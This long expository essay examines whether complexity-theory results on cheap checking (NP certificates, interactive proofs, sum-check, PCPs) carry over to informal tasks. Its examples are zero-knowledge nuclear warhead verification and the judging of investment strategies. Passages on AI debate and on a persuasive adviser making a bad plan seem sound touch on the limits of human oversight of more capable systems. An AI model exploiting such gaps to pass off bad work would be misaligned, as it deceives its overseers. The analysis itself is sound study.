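# Whether Complexity Theory's Results on Cheap Checking Apply to Informal Real-World Tasks

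## What the theorems about cheap checking say

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources a task requires, whatever method is used. Some of its best-known results are about checking. Many answers that seem very hard to find are easy to check, and a weak computer can check claims it could never work out alone by questioning a strong computer that it does not trust. Cryptographers build on these results. Other people cite them to support hopes about very different work, such as the hope that an investor can judge a strategy she could never have devised, that a committee can vet scientific advice beyond its expertise, or that people can safely delegate work to machines more capable than themselves.

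The theorems cover only formal tasks, which have an exactly defined input and an exact test of correctness that a machine can apply. Business strategy, scientific judgment and engineering advice are mostly informal tasks. Nobody has an agreed exact test for the answer when it arrives, and people or later events determine whether the work succeeded. A transfer is a claim that a theorem about formal tasks also holds, or roughly holds, for an informal one. Whether a given transfer is correct depends a good deal on the theorems' exact conditions, so this section covers those first.

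### Certificates and NP

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about inputs of a given kind. For example, the input might be a network of points with lines joining some pairs of them, and the question whether each point can be given one of three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. Complexity theorists judge a method by how its running time grows with the length n of the input. They call it efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

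Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for three-coloring. Trying every assignment of colors to a network of 1,000 points could take up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, a number with 478 digits. But checking a proposed coloring only requires confirming that the two points joined by each line have different colors. The coloring is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm a "yes" answer quickly.

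NP is the class of decision problems that have such certificates. More precisely, a problem belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure V, called the verifier, and a polynomial p such that, for every input x, the right answer is "yes" if and only if V accepts the pair (x, w) for some certificate w no longer than p(length of x). The bound on the certificate's length ensures that V can read all of it in time polynomial in the length of x. The definition doesn't require certificates for "no" answers. For example, nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove, for every network without a valid three-coloring, that no such coloring exists.

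P is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with no help. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. Oded Goldreich's *Invitation to Complexity Theory* (2012) expresses this belief in terms of proofs, saying that for some theorems, finding a proof is harder than checking one. The definition of NP guarantees that checking a supplied solution is fast. The claim that finding one is sometimes slow is very well supported, but no one has proved it.

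### Checking by asking questions

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced a looser form of checking called the interactive proof. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier may toss coins and ask questions before accepting or rejecting it.

Suppose a prover claims that two networks, A and B, differ in structure, meaning that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. A certificate for this is hard to find, since the claim rules out every possible relabeling. The verifier can still test it by picking A or B with a secret coin toss, scrambling the labels, showing the prover the result and asking which network it came from. If A and B differ, the prover, which has unlimited computing power, always answers correctly. If they are the same network with different labels, the scrambled copy gives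 no information about the coin toss, so the prover has to guess. It would guess correctly twenty times in a row about once in a million tries. Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1987 that this problem has an interactive proof, according to the chronology in *Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course.

*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) defines an interactive proof by two conditions. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover, whatever its strategy and computing power, can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3. The exact thresholds are a convention, because repeating the protocol can make the error probability arbitrarily small. The verifier's randomness is essential, because a prover that could predict every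 question could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the verifier would then be checking an ordinary written proof.

*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) established exactly which problems a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning a prover. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with such a verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomially growing amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir proved that the two classes are the same. PSPACE contains all of NP, and researchers believe that it is vastly larger. It includes, for example, the question of which player can force a win in many board games with a bounded number of moves, where a full analysis may run through exponentially many positions. By questioning a prover, a polynomial-time verifier can become almost certain of the result of that analysis without repeating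 it.

### A worked example of the sum-check protocol

The main tool behind the theorem is the sum-check protocol. A prover claims to know the total of a formula's values over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables. With thirty variables there are over a billion combinations, and each extra variable doubles the number. The verifier has to confirm the total while evaluating the formula only once.

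An example with two variables shows the mechanism. Let g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3y, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101 (so 111 becomes 10). When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(1,0) = 2, g(0,1) = 3 and g(1,1) = 6, which add up to 11. Suppose the verifier has not added them up.

1. The prover claims that the total is 11.
2. The prover adds up g over y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, and sends the resulting expression, 5X + 3. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they make 11.
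3. The verifier draws a random number between 0 and 100, say 10, and sends it. Since 5·10 + 3 = 53, the prover now has to defend a smaller claim: g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 53.
4. The prover sends g with x fixed at 10 and y open, which is 20 + 13Y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 20 and 33, and confirms that they make 53.
5. The verifier draws again, say 7. The prover's expression gives 20 + 91 = 111, which is 10 modulo 101.
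6. The verifier works out g(10,7) itself: 20 + 70 + 21 = 111, again 10. The two agree, and it accepts.

Now suppose the prover lies and claims 12. It cannot send 5X + 3, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. It has to send another straight-line expression whose values add up to 12, say 6X + 3, since g is linear in each variable and the verifier rejects anything more complicated. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. The lie therefore survives this round only if the verifier draws 0, a chance of 1 in 101, after which the prover could go back to telling the truth. With the draw of 10, the prover must now defend the claim that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 63, when the true figure is 53. It needs a second false line, say 20 + 23Y, which meets the true line only at Y = 0. The draw of 7 gives 20 + 161 = 181, or 80 modulo 101. The verifier finds that g(10,7)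 is 10, and rejects.

In each round, at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier can draw lets a false claim pass, so over two rounds a false total goes undetected with probability at most 2/101, about 2 percent. Thaler gives the general bound as vd/|F|, where v is the number of variables, d the highest power of any single variable and |F| the number of values the verifier draws from. In practice, cryptographers replace 101 with a number of at least 2¹²⁸, which makes the probability negligible.

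The original question concerned g only at zeros and ones, but in the last step the verifier computed g(10,7). If x and y stand for yes-or-no facts, with 0 for false and 1 for true, then "x = 10" has no meaning. The protocol works because g is a formula, which can be evaluated at 10 as easily as at 1. Logical statements can also be written as formulas: y AND z becomes y·z, NOT y becomes 1 − y, and y OR z becomes y + z − y·z. Each formula agrees with ordinary logic on zeros and ones and also has values everywhere else.

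Suppose instead that the verifier has no formula, only a box that returns g(x, y) when x and y are 0 or 1. Exactly one formula of the right simple shape fits the four answers, so g(10,7) still has a definite value, but it comes to

54·g(0,0) − 60·g(1,0) − 63·g(0,1) + 70·g(1,1),

and the verifier must open the box all four times to work it out. With thirty variables it must open it a billion times, and the saving is gone. Theorists call such a box an oracle: it answers questions, but nobody can inspect its inner workings. A result relativizes if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not. In 1987, as the Boston University notes record, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle with which even some problems whose "no" answers have short certificates lack interactive proofs. The later theorem had to use the insides of the formula. This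 becomes a serious obstacle for anyone who models human judgment as an oracle.

### Proofs that a reader can spot-check

A mathematician who suspects an error in a long proof usually has to read all of it, because a single bad line can invalidate it. The PCP theorem (for probabilistically checkable proofs) gives a way to avoid this. Anyone who has a formal proof can efficiently rewrite it in a redundant format in which any error shows up almost everywhere, so a reader who checks a few random places will probably find a contradiction. In the version stated in Sudan's *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs*, the verifier reads a constant number of bits, always accepts a correct proof of a valid theorem, and rejects any purported proof of a false one with a probability that does not shrink as proofs get longer. *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, by Harsha and Sudan, reduces the number to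 16 bits, with a chance of nearly one half of catching a false proof. Twenty independent tries read 320 bits in total and miss a false proof about once in a million times. The rewritten proof is much longer, however. In Harsha and Sudan's construction its length grows slightly faster than the cube of the original length, so a proof of a million bits becomes one of more than 10¹⁸ bits. The verifier must still read the statement of the theorem in full, and the guarantee applies only to that statement.

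### What the results take for granted

NP, IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem all presuppose an exactly stated problem, with a definition that settles whether the right answer is yes or no for every possible input. Allowing approximate answers does not automatically make a problem easier. Goldreich points out that for many problems even a very loose approximation is as hard to find as the exact solution, while for others it is much easier, and determining which requires a separate proof.

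The theorems also assume that the verifier has the input. In complexity theory, as Goldreich puts it, the problem "contains all necessary information", and solving it means making explicit what is implicit in it. A network determines whether any coloring of it works, but a business plan of any length doesn't determine whether customers will want the product, so a reader can't work that out from the plan with any amount of computing power.

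The theorems also assume that the verifier makes no mistakes. The 2 percent chance of error in the example comes entirely from its random draws. If it had miscalculated 5·10 + 3 as 54, it would have rejected an honest prover. If it made the same mistake every time and the prover knew, the prover could exploit it to get a false total accepted. Even ordinary rounding is a problem, because computers handle most decimals approximately and standard sum-check needs exact arithmetic. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, constructs a version that tolerates small discrepancies. Its protection is strong when the prover's false total is off by much more than the verifier's tolerance, and weakens gradually as the error approaches that tolerance. This is progress toward messier settings, but someone must still be able to put a numerical bound on the discrepancy.

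The last condition is efficiency, which describes how the required resources grow on the worst inputs, not how much a particular job needs. Even a polynomial amount of computation can be enormous. Thaler recalls that naive implementations of general-purpose protocols would have had "comically high concrete costs", with the prover taking trillions of years even on very short computations. A decade of engineering brought some of these protocols into practical use, mostly in cryptography, but they still require fairly heavy computation from the prover. The focus on worst cases also helps the checker, because soundness holds for every input and against every dishonest strategy, a much stronger guarantee than a good average record.

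### Does NP show that checking is easy?

NP is by definition the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general, though people often cite P and NP as evidence that checking is easier than doing. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a blog post for AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth states the conclusion one can fairly draw, which is that among problems for which checking is easy, checking is easier than finding.

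Wentworth also gives an opposite example, in which producing a solution is easier than checking it. Writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever, is trivial. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can correctly decide whether every program halts, so checking is impossible in general.

The technical objections in the discussion under the post have merit. The comparison changes the meaning of "find". In NP, the input is given and someone must find a certificate for it, while in the example, the person doing the work picks the input. That person could also supply evidence. A number that is the product of two large primes is easy to make and, as far as anyone knows, hard to recognize, but whoever made it can hand over the two primes, which makes the check quick. For a fixed decision problem with a free choice of certificates, checking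 never has to be harder than solving, because the verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself.

Another reply is that, in practice, a user who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose behavior she cannot make out and ask for another. One commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile measures 6.0000001 inches, the buyer can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler. Wentworth answered that this works less well against an adversary, who would look for answers that seem clear but are not. He also suspected that everyday checking feels easy because little depends on catching every error. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, but hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing an error carried the death penalty.

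Both sides are describing something true, and the vocabulary of interactive proofs helps show where they differ. A user who sends back every unclear answer loses some completeness, because she rejects some good work. In return she gets soundness, but only if no bad answer can seem clear to her. When she is checking whether programs halt, she can guarantee this by accepting only programs with no loops or recursion. That rule rejects nearly every useful program, but it never accepts one that runs forever. Nobody has such a rule for business strategies. The user has to rely on her sense that a plan is clear, and a persuasive adviser can give her that sense about a bad plan.

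The optimist in the discussion also argued that an outsider can often expose an error with little effort. Security holes in software are hard to find, but once someone points one out, confirming it is usually easy, and in disputed cases the person can carry out the attack. This is true, but it favors claims that something is wrong. The claim that a piece of software has no holes can't be demonstrated this way, and in that respect it resembles the claim that a network has no valid three-coloring.

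The word "easy" is also ambiguous. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, believes checking is generally easy in absolute terms, a stronger claim than the slogan that checking is easier than doing. Checking can be easier than doing and still be hard. For example, a 100-hour review takes less time than a 1,000-hour design, but it is no use to a client who can spare only two hours.

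### Formal tasks, informal tasks and the space between

Nothing so far gives a way of telling which tasks the theorems reach. Herbert Simon, an economist who was also one of the founders of artificial intelligence, worked on a closely related distinction in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He gave six criteria for a well-structured problem, adding that problems meet them to varying degrees:

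1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
2. Some scheme of description, a "problem space", can represent the starting point, the goal and every state that the solver might reach or consider on the way.
3. The scheme can also represent every move between states, including moves that the solver considers and the rules forbid.
4. It can represent any knowledge that the solver may acquire about the problem.
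5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the scheme reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The definition of a formal task used here keeps the first criterion and adds an exactly defined input. The other five have more to do with finding solutions, and a task can fail some of them and still be easy to check. Simon's example is proving theorems in formal logic. A mechanical proof checker satisfies the first criterion, and the task involves no outside world that could be described wrongly. But someone looking for a proof may need an analogy or a method from outside the original scheme, which violates the fourth criterion. The theorems about checking rely on this combination of open-ended search and routine checking.

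Designing a house is at the other end. The architect starts without a definite test for a good design, let alone a mechanical one. No one can list all the options beforehand, because the architect may think of arches, a geodesic dome or walls of ice. The drawings are also an imperfect guide to how the building will turn out. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though Wright did not design them to.

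Chess falls between the other two. In principle the best move is well defined, but in practice a chess program picks the move that scores highest under a formula it can compute. This substitute problem is well structured, but the move that solves it may still lose the game.

Simon concluded that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones (ISPs). He thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers." He was mainly interested in whether computers could solve ill-structured problems, and was optimistic that they could. But his remark also raises a difficulty for checking, because if formal tasks come from informal ones, someone had to convert them, and a theorem about the formal task doesn't show whether they did it well.

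### Three ways to carry a theorem over

People who make transfers proceed in different ways, and each goes wrong differently. Simon's house can serve for all of them.

One way is to model the task exactly. A theorist describes the house as a set of beams with stated strengths and the inspector as someone who can measure any beam without error, then proves that an inspector who measures a few beams at random will catch an unsafe frame. The theorem holds for any house and inspector that fit this description. A critic has to dispute the description, perhaps by arguing that the inspector's readings are off or that the danger is in the joints. Because the assumptions are explicit, the critic knows which ones to question and can often test them.

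Arguing by analogy is much looser. Someone observes that checking a proof is easier than finding it and infers that inspecting a house is probably easier than designing one. The inference may well be right, but the theorem does not support it the way it supports a claim about colorings, because the house has no certificate and no verifier. Any support comes from experience with houses, and that evidence would be just as strong if nobody had ever defined NP. An analogy can still suggest ideas, such as asking the architect random questions that she could not have prepared for.

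The remaining way is to formalize the task, which means restating it in an exact language that a machine can check. The client and the architect turn the brief into exact requirements, such as a minimum floor area for each room, a load that the roof must bear, and a limit on the noise that passes through a wall. The theorems then apply in full to the formalized task, but the translation may be wrong. If nobody wrote down that the roof must keep out rain, a leaking roof passes every check. This kind of mismatch between the formal statement and the intended meaning is called misformalization. Detecting it is itself an informal task, because the list of requirements can only be compared with what the client wanted.

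Actual proposals often mix these approaches. For example, the plan to have two AI advisers argue opposite sides before a human judge combines an exact model of a judge with an analogy between that model and a person. It helps to ask separately whether each step relies on a proof, a resemblance or a translation, since a proof at one step doesn't strengthen a resemblance at the next.

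## Inspecting a nuclear warhead without seeing its design

Suppose someone says she can tell Coca-Cola from Pepsi, and a friend doubts it. Out of her sight, he fills 20 cups, tossing a coin to choose the drink for each, and then asks her to name them. If she is guessing, she gets all 20 right about once in a million tries. The friend can run this test even if both drinks taste the same to him.

Real tasters make mistakes, so he may have to allow a few. A woman who names the drink correctly 95 times out of 100 would get all 20 cups right only about 36 percent of the time. If he passes anyone who gets at least 17 right, she passes 98 percent of the time, but a guesser's chance of passing rises to about 1 in 780. Pouring more cups lowers that chance again.

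Cryptography teachers use the cola test as an exercise, for example in *Exercises Zero Knowledge (1)*, because it works like the interactive proof that two networks differ, with drinks in place of networks. Mathew (2011) introduces the network protocol with a color-blind verifier who holds a red apple and a green one. Relabeling a network at random provably removes every clue except its structure, but in the physical versions the person running the test has to remove the extra clues. If the Pepsi is colder, the taster can pass by noticing the temperature.

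He also learns very little, because he filled the cups and each correct answer only repeats what he already knew. He gets no hint of how she does it. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if, apart from confidence in the claim, it gives the verifier nothing he could not have produced alone. In the network version, a dishonest verifier could try to get more by sending a third network and learning from the prover's answer which of the two it matches. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson prevented this by making the verifier first prove that he already knows the answer.

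### The inspector's problem

Arms-control inspectors face a similar conflict between proof and secrecy. Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors can check these limits by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026, as Philenews' *Σε επικίνδυνα μονοπάτια ο πλανήτης* reported. A future treaty might also cover short-range weapons and warheads in storage. Inspectors would then have to confirm that each object a country offers for dismantlement is a real warhead, since the country could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. A neutron image might confirm this, but it would also reveal the warhead's design.

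The usual proposal is an information barrier, a machine that measures the object, hides the measurement and shows a green or red light. The host, the country that owns the weapons, has to be sure the machine doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure nobody has rigged the light. But the host can't let the inspector examine the machine afterwards, because it has handled secrets. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suspected that no machine would satisfy both sides at once.

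The two sides also have to decide what the machine should look for. One method is to agree on a list of attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But Glaser, Barak and Goldston pointed out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that once the two sides fix the thresholds, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. They preferred to compare each object with a template, a warhead that the inspector already accepts as real. This method doesn't require the two sides to define a warhead.

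### How the protocol works

Glaser, Barak and Goldston published their method in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It uses bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay and add up over several exposures. The detectors contain no electronics that anyone could tamper with. The steps below follow their 2013 paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, with illustrative figures for a single detector position.

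1. The inspector picks a template, and the host seals it and the test item in containers.
2. The two sides agree on a number called N_max, the count a detector would reach with nothing in the beam, say 1,000.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions she wants to use.
4. The host knows the design, so it can work out what a genuine warhead will produce at each position. If the answer at one position is 400, it preloads the detector there with 600 bubbles. It prepares two such sets of detectors and hides the preloads from the inspector.
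5. The inspector chooses which set goes behind the template and which behind the test item.
6. A generator sends neutrons through both objects, and the two sides count the bubbles. Where the objects match, 600 plus 400 makes 1,000 in both sets.

Suppose the test item is a fake that lets more neutrons through and adds 500 bubbles at that position. With the proper preload, the detector ends up at 1,100. Bubble counts vary randomly, by about 32 either way when the average is 1,000, so an excess of 100 is suspicious, and many detectors together make it unmistakable. The host could preload one set with 500 so that the fake produces the expected 1,000. But it has to prepare the sets before it knows which one the inspector will put behind the fake. If she puts the doctored set behind the template, that set reads 900 and the other reads 1,100. The host therefore avoids detection half the time, and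 its chance of avoiding detection in all five of five rounds with fresh detectors is about 3 percent.

When the objects match, the inspector sees only readings near 1,000. She could have generated these numbers herself before the inspection, so they give her no information about the warhead's shape or materials. However, the preload must also vary randomly. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in the detector, only the other 400 would vary, so the readings would vary by about 20 instead of 32. An inspector who saw enough readings could calculate the secret number from that spread. The preload will have its own random variation if the host makes those bubbles with neutrons too.

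The design stays secret only if the host is honest, so a country that cheats risks its secrets as well as its reputation. If the objects differ, the readings are no longer flat, and their pattern reveals part of the preload, and therefore part of the design.

### Simulations and physical tests

In the 2013 paper, Glaser and colleagues tested the idea on a computer model of the British Test Object, a set of nested shells of ordinary materials that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. The fake had lead rings in place of tungsten ones. They set the threshold so that 5 percent of genuine items would fail and need a retest. With their best statistical test, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to bring the fake's chance of passing below 1 percent. For the Nature paper, they raised N_max to 5,000 and also simulated a subtler fraud, the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7 percent of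 the total.

The neutrons in these simulations do not distinguish well between isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons, so the test could miss a fake containing uranium or plutonium of the wrong grade. In a 2015 talk at Los Alamos, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston proposed a second beam of lower energy and simulated it on a plutonium ball, with N_max set to 10,000. The fake was a ball of the same size in which the share of plutonium-239 fell from 93.7 to 81.2 percent.

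Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) then built a small version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel under a metal hood stood in for the warhead, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. They preloaded the detectors to match a reference arrangement of cubes and put five arrangements in the beam, each ten times, for a combined N_max of 1,191.

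| Arrangement in the beam | Chance that a matching item gives readings at least this uneven |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.474 |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One aluminum cube in place of a steel one | 0.013 |

Three of the fakes were obvious. The last would fail a test with a 5 percent threshold but pass one with a 1 percent threshold, and the team recommended a tighter criterion or repeated testing for differences that small. The experiment tested the measurement at one angle and one neutron energy. It didn't include the inspector's choice between sets, because every preload matched the reference. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, where the work took place, later described plans for an experiment on nuclear materials of the same shape but different isotopes.

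A group at MIT approached the isotope problem differently. Each isotope absorbs slow neutrons at its own characteristic energies, so the neutrons that pass through an object reveal its material and shape. To hide this information, the host places a filter of undisclosed composition in the beam with the object. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* describes simulations of the method, and *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports a later experiment. Molybdenum and tungsten stood in for plutonium, according to Engineers Ireland's *How to dismantle a nuclear bomb*. The inspector can still infer the combined mass of object and filter, which gives her an upper limit on the object's mass, so the host has to make the filter thick enough that the limit is useless to her. The group estimated that 1 to 2 kilograms of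 weapons-grade plutonium in the filter would be enough.

*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes running a neural network on measurements that stay encrypted throughout. According to the paper, nobody had yet fully worked out an optimal protocol, despite decades of research.

### What made the transfer work

The inspector wants to know whether an object is a warhead. The protocol tests something narrower, whether one object is the same as another, which can be tested exactly. The two sides agree beforehand on the angles, N_max, how much difference to tolerate, and a statistical rule that each can compute for itself. The inspector makes the random choice after the host has committed itself.

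With these in place, the host's chance of cheating undetected can be calculated. Suppose there are ten objects, the template and nine declared warheads, and all nine warheads are fakes with matching preloads. Every preload matches its object only if the one genuine preload ends up behind the template, a chance of 1 in 10. If the measurement misses a mismatch 10 percent of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent, the figure that Philippe and colleagues give. A second independent inspection would reduce it to about 4 percent. Faking only five of the ten objects would be worse for the host, because the five matching preloads could end up behind any of 252 groups of five objects, only one of which is right. The host does best by faking either one warhead or all nine.

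The 10 percent in that calculation is an assumption about physics, whereas the matching limit in the sum-check protocol, that a false line can meet the true one in at most one point, is a theorem. Philippe and colleagues have to assume that any significantly different object, however the host designs it, will look different from at least one angle at one neutron energy, and that the chance of missing the difference there has a known limit. Four arrangements of cubes are weak evidence for a claim about every possible fake. But the assumption is explicit, and both countries can test it by building the best fakes they can and putting them in the beam.

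A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, looked for such weak points in the proposal. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues first objected that the measurements are too slow to repeat many times. A computer can repeat a cryptographic challenge thousands of times, but a neutron measurement may take from tens of minutes to hours, and the panel could not imagine many more than a few tens per object. They also worried about leaks that involve no cheating. If the warhead is slightly misaligned, its edges show up in the readings, and errors too small to see in one inspection could add up over many. If the beam failed to switch on, the readings would reveal the whole preload.

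Some of these problems look fixable. The two sides could tip all the detectors into a box and count them without regard to position. Glaser and Goldston suggested photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host could then check the detectors privately for leaks before releasing them, and the inspector could later compare them with the photographs. This would also partly address the panel's warning that a host free to withhold results could undo the benefit of the inspector's choice.

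### Whether the template is a warhead

The panel's most important objection was that every object in the inspection could be an identical empty container. Every reading would then be flat, and the proof would be correct even though there were no warheads. Marleau and colleagues saw no way around this within the protocol, and its inventors didn't claim one. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013).

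They suggested taking the template from a site where weapons are deployed, chosen at random. A country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack has a strong reason to keep real warheads on them, and it can't know which one the inspector will pick. She could also pick several of the same type and compare them with one another by the same method. That would probably reveal dummies if only some of the warheads were fake, but not if all of them were. The argument is sensible, and most people would probably accept it. But it depends on how governments behave, and nobody can quantify it as Philippe and colleagues did for a swapped preload.

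The inspector has to stay confident that the template is genuine, because every later inspection uses it. Somebody therefore has to guard it with seals and continuous monitoring, possibly for years. If the guarding fails once, the host could swap in a dummy, and every later inspection would compare warheads with the dummy.

The two sides would also have to persuade other governments, and zero-knowledge makes this harder. A record of the inspection contains only numbers that the two sides could have made up, so it proves nothing to anyone who wasn't there. That is often an advantage in cryptography, but the Sandia panel pointed out that in arms control both sides may want to show the rest of the world that they aren't colluding.

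The protocol also covers only the objects the host presents for inspection. Glaser and Goldston described the problem of covert warheads outside the inspection system as very important but did not address it. Some researchers have worked on the records that countries exchange, as in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), but encryption can't reveal a warhead that a country left out of its records.

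## Recognizing a good investment or business strategy

The warhead inspectors couldn't test whether an object was a warhead, so they tested whether it matched another object. An investor reading a proposal has no ready substitute for the question of whether the strategy will make money, and the answer depends on events that haven't happened. Even so, complexity theorists have used investment strategies as an example of something easier to recognize than to find.

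### Aaronson's remark about Warren Buffett

Scott Aaronson's blog post *Reasons to believe* (September 2006) gives ten arguments that P and NP differ. In the ninth, he says that if they were equal, there would be no basic gap between solving a problem and recognizing its solution. Anyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart, and "everyone who could recognize a good investment strategy would be Warren Buffett".

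The argument is that if P equals NP, a computer can quickly find any answer it can quickly check. A person who can tell good strategies from bad ones could then turn her test into a program and have the computer search for a strategy that passes. But many people seem able to recognize good work and very few can produce it, so P and NP probably differ.

A commenter asked whether a puzzle about networks could be as rich as creativity in general. Aaronson answered that it was as rich as any creativity whose results can be "rapidly checked by computer", and conceded that Mozart was "a tougher sell than Gauss and Buffett". The part of this remark that needs defending is its grouping of the investor with the mathematician. A computer can check a formal proof line by line. If nobody can check an investment strategy in that way, finding a good one isn't an NP problem, and a proof that P equals NP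 would not make anyone as good an investor as Warren Buffett.

Little in complexity theory depends on the remark. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014), Aaronson retired the earlier post and called its "literary eloquence" a serious mistake. He argues instead that researchers have sorted tens of thousands of problems into those with fast methods and the hardest ones in NP, and that no problem has ever turned out to belong to both groups, despite many near misses.

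Another complexity theorist, Avi Wigderson, proposed in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (2009) that for many of the questions people seriously study, they expect to recognize a solution efficiently when they see one. He applied the idea first to mathematics, then to science, engineering, economics and, more tentatively, the arts. His economic examples included setting prices against competitors and choosing interest rates. He argued that because people, companies and governments make such decisions every day, they must have efficient criteria for preferring one action to another.

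That is true, but a criterion for choosing may be a poor test of whether the choice is good. A board that always approves the plan with the highest forecast profit can apply its criterion quickly. If P equaled NP, a computer could quickly write the plan that scores best on it, and that plan would probably be unrealistic. Wigderson's claim is sound relative to the criteria people have, and he made it conditional on someone being able to formalize the checking. An earlier survey of his, quoted in *Why P Does Not Equal NP*, likewise limited the claim to creativity of "the abundant, verifiable kind". He has sometimes dropped the condition, as when he told The Peterman Post in an interview, "All the problems we want to solve are really NP problems."

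### Fitting past prices and predicting future ones

The investor's task can be made into an NP problem if it concerns only the past. Aaronson wrote in an earlier paper, *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, that if P equaled NP, a computer could quickly find the smallest circuit (an arrangement of simple logical operations) that outputs a table of historical stock prices. He thought it conceivable that studying this circuit would lead to an easy fortune on Wall Street.

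The formal problem is to decide whether some rule within a given size limit reproduces a given list of past price movements. The certificate is the rule, and the verifier runs it and compares its output with the list.

It's less obvious why a short rule that fits the past should predict the future. Aaronson's answer was, "that which we can compress we can understand", and we can predict what we can understand. A calculation partly supports this. Five years contain about 1,260 trading days. If each day's price goes either up or down, there are 2¹²⁶⁰ possible histories, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ rules can be written in at most 100 bits. If prices moved like coin tosses, the chance that any of those rules would reproduce the whole history would be below 1 in 2¹¹⁵⁹. Anyone who found one could therefore be sure that it reflected a real regularity, however many rules they had tried.

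No one expects to find a rule like that for a stock market. A useful trading rule might predict the market's direction correctly on 53 percent of days, or 668 out of 1,260. A rule that guesses at random does at least that well about one time in 60. There are so many short rules that a vast number of them will fit the past this well by luck, which makes the fit almost no evidence for any one of them.

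Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, formalized the task differently. He considered weak-form market efficiency, the hypothesis that current prices already reflect all the information in past prices, so nobody can profit by studying past prices. On each of n past days, a trader could have bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stayed out, which gives 3ⁿ possible sequences of positions. Checking whether one sequence made money takes a single pass through the data, but trying them all is infeasible when n is large. Maymin concluded that if P and NP differ, the patterns will outgrow investors' combined ability to search for them, and markets will become less efficient as price histories get longer.

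He saw that the first version was too loose, because one of the 3ⁿ sequences always bets correctly every day, and it can be picked out only in hindsight. He therefore required a strategy to be a fixed rule that depends only on the most recent t movements. With t = 3, for example, there are eight patterns of ups and downs, so a strategy that only buys or stays out is a list of eight instructions, one for each pattern.

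This repair also makes the best list easy to find if trading is free and only total past profit matters. The trader goes through the data once, adds up the price changes that followed each pattern, and buys after the patterns with a positive total. Any difficulty in the search must come from further conditions, such as Maymin's requirement that the profit be statistically significant. But as he acknowledged, nobody can judge significance from the data alone. Past profits do not by themselves show that a strategy will work again, so the checker also has to assume a model of how prices normally behave. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) uses Maymin's result as a premise in arguing that no market can be both efficient and competitive, so its conclusion has the same problem.

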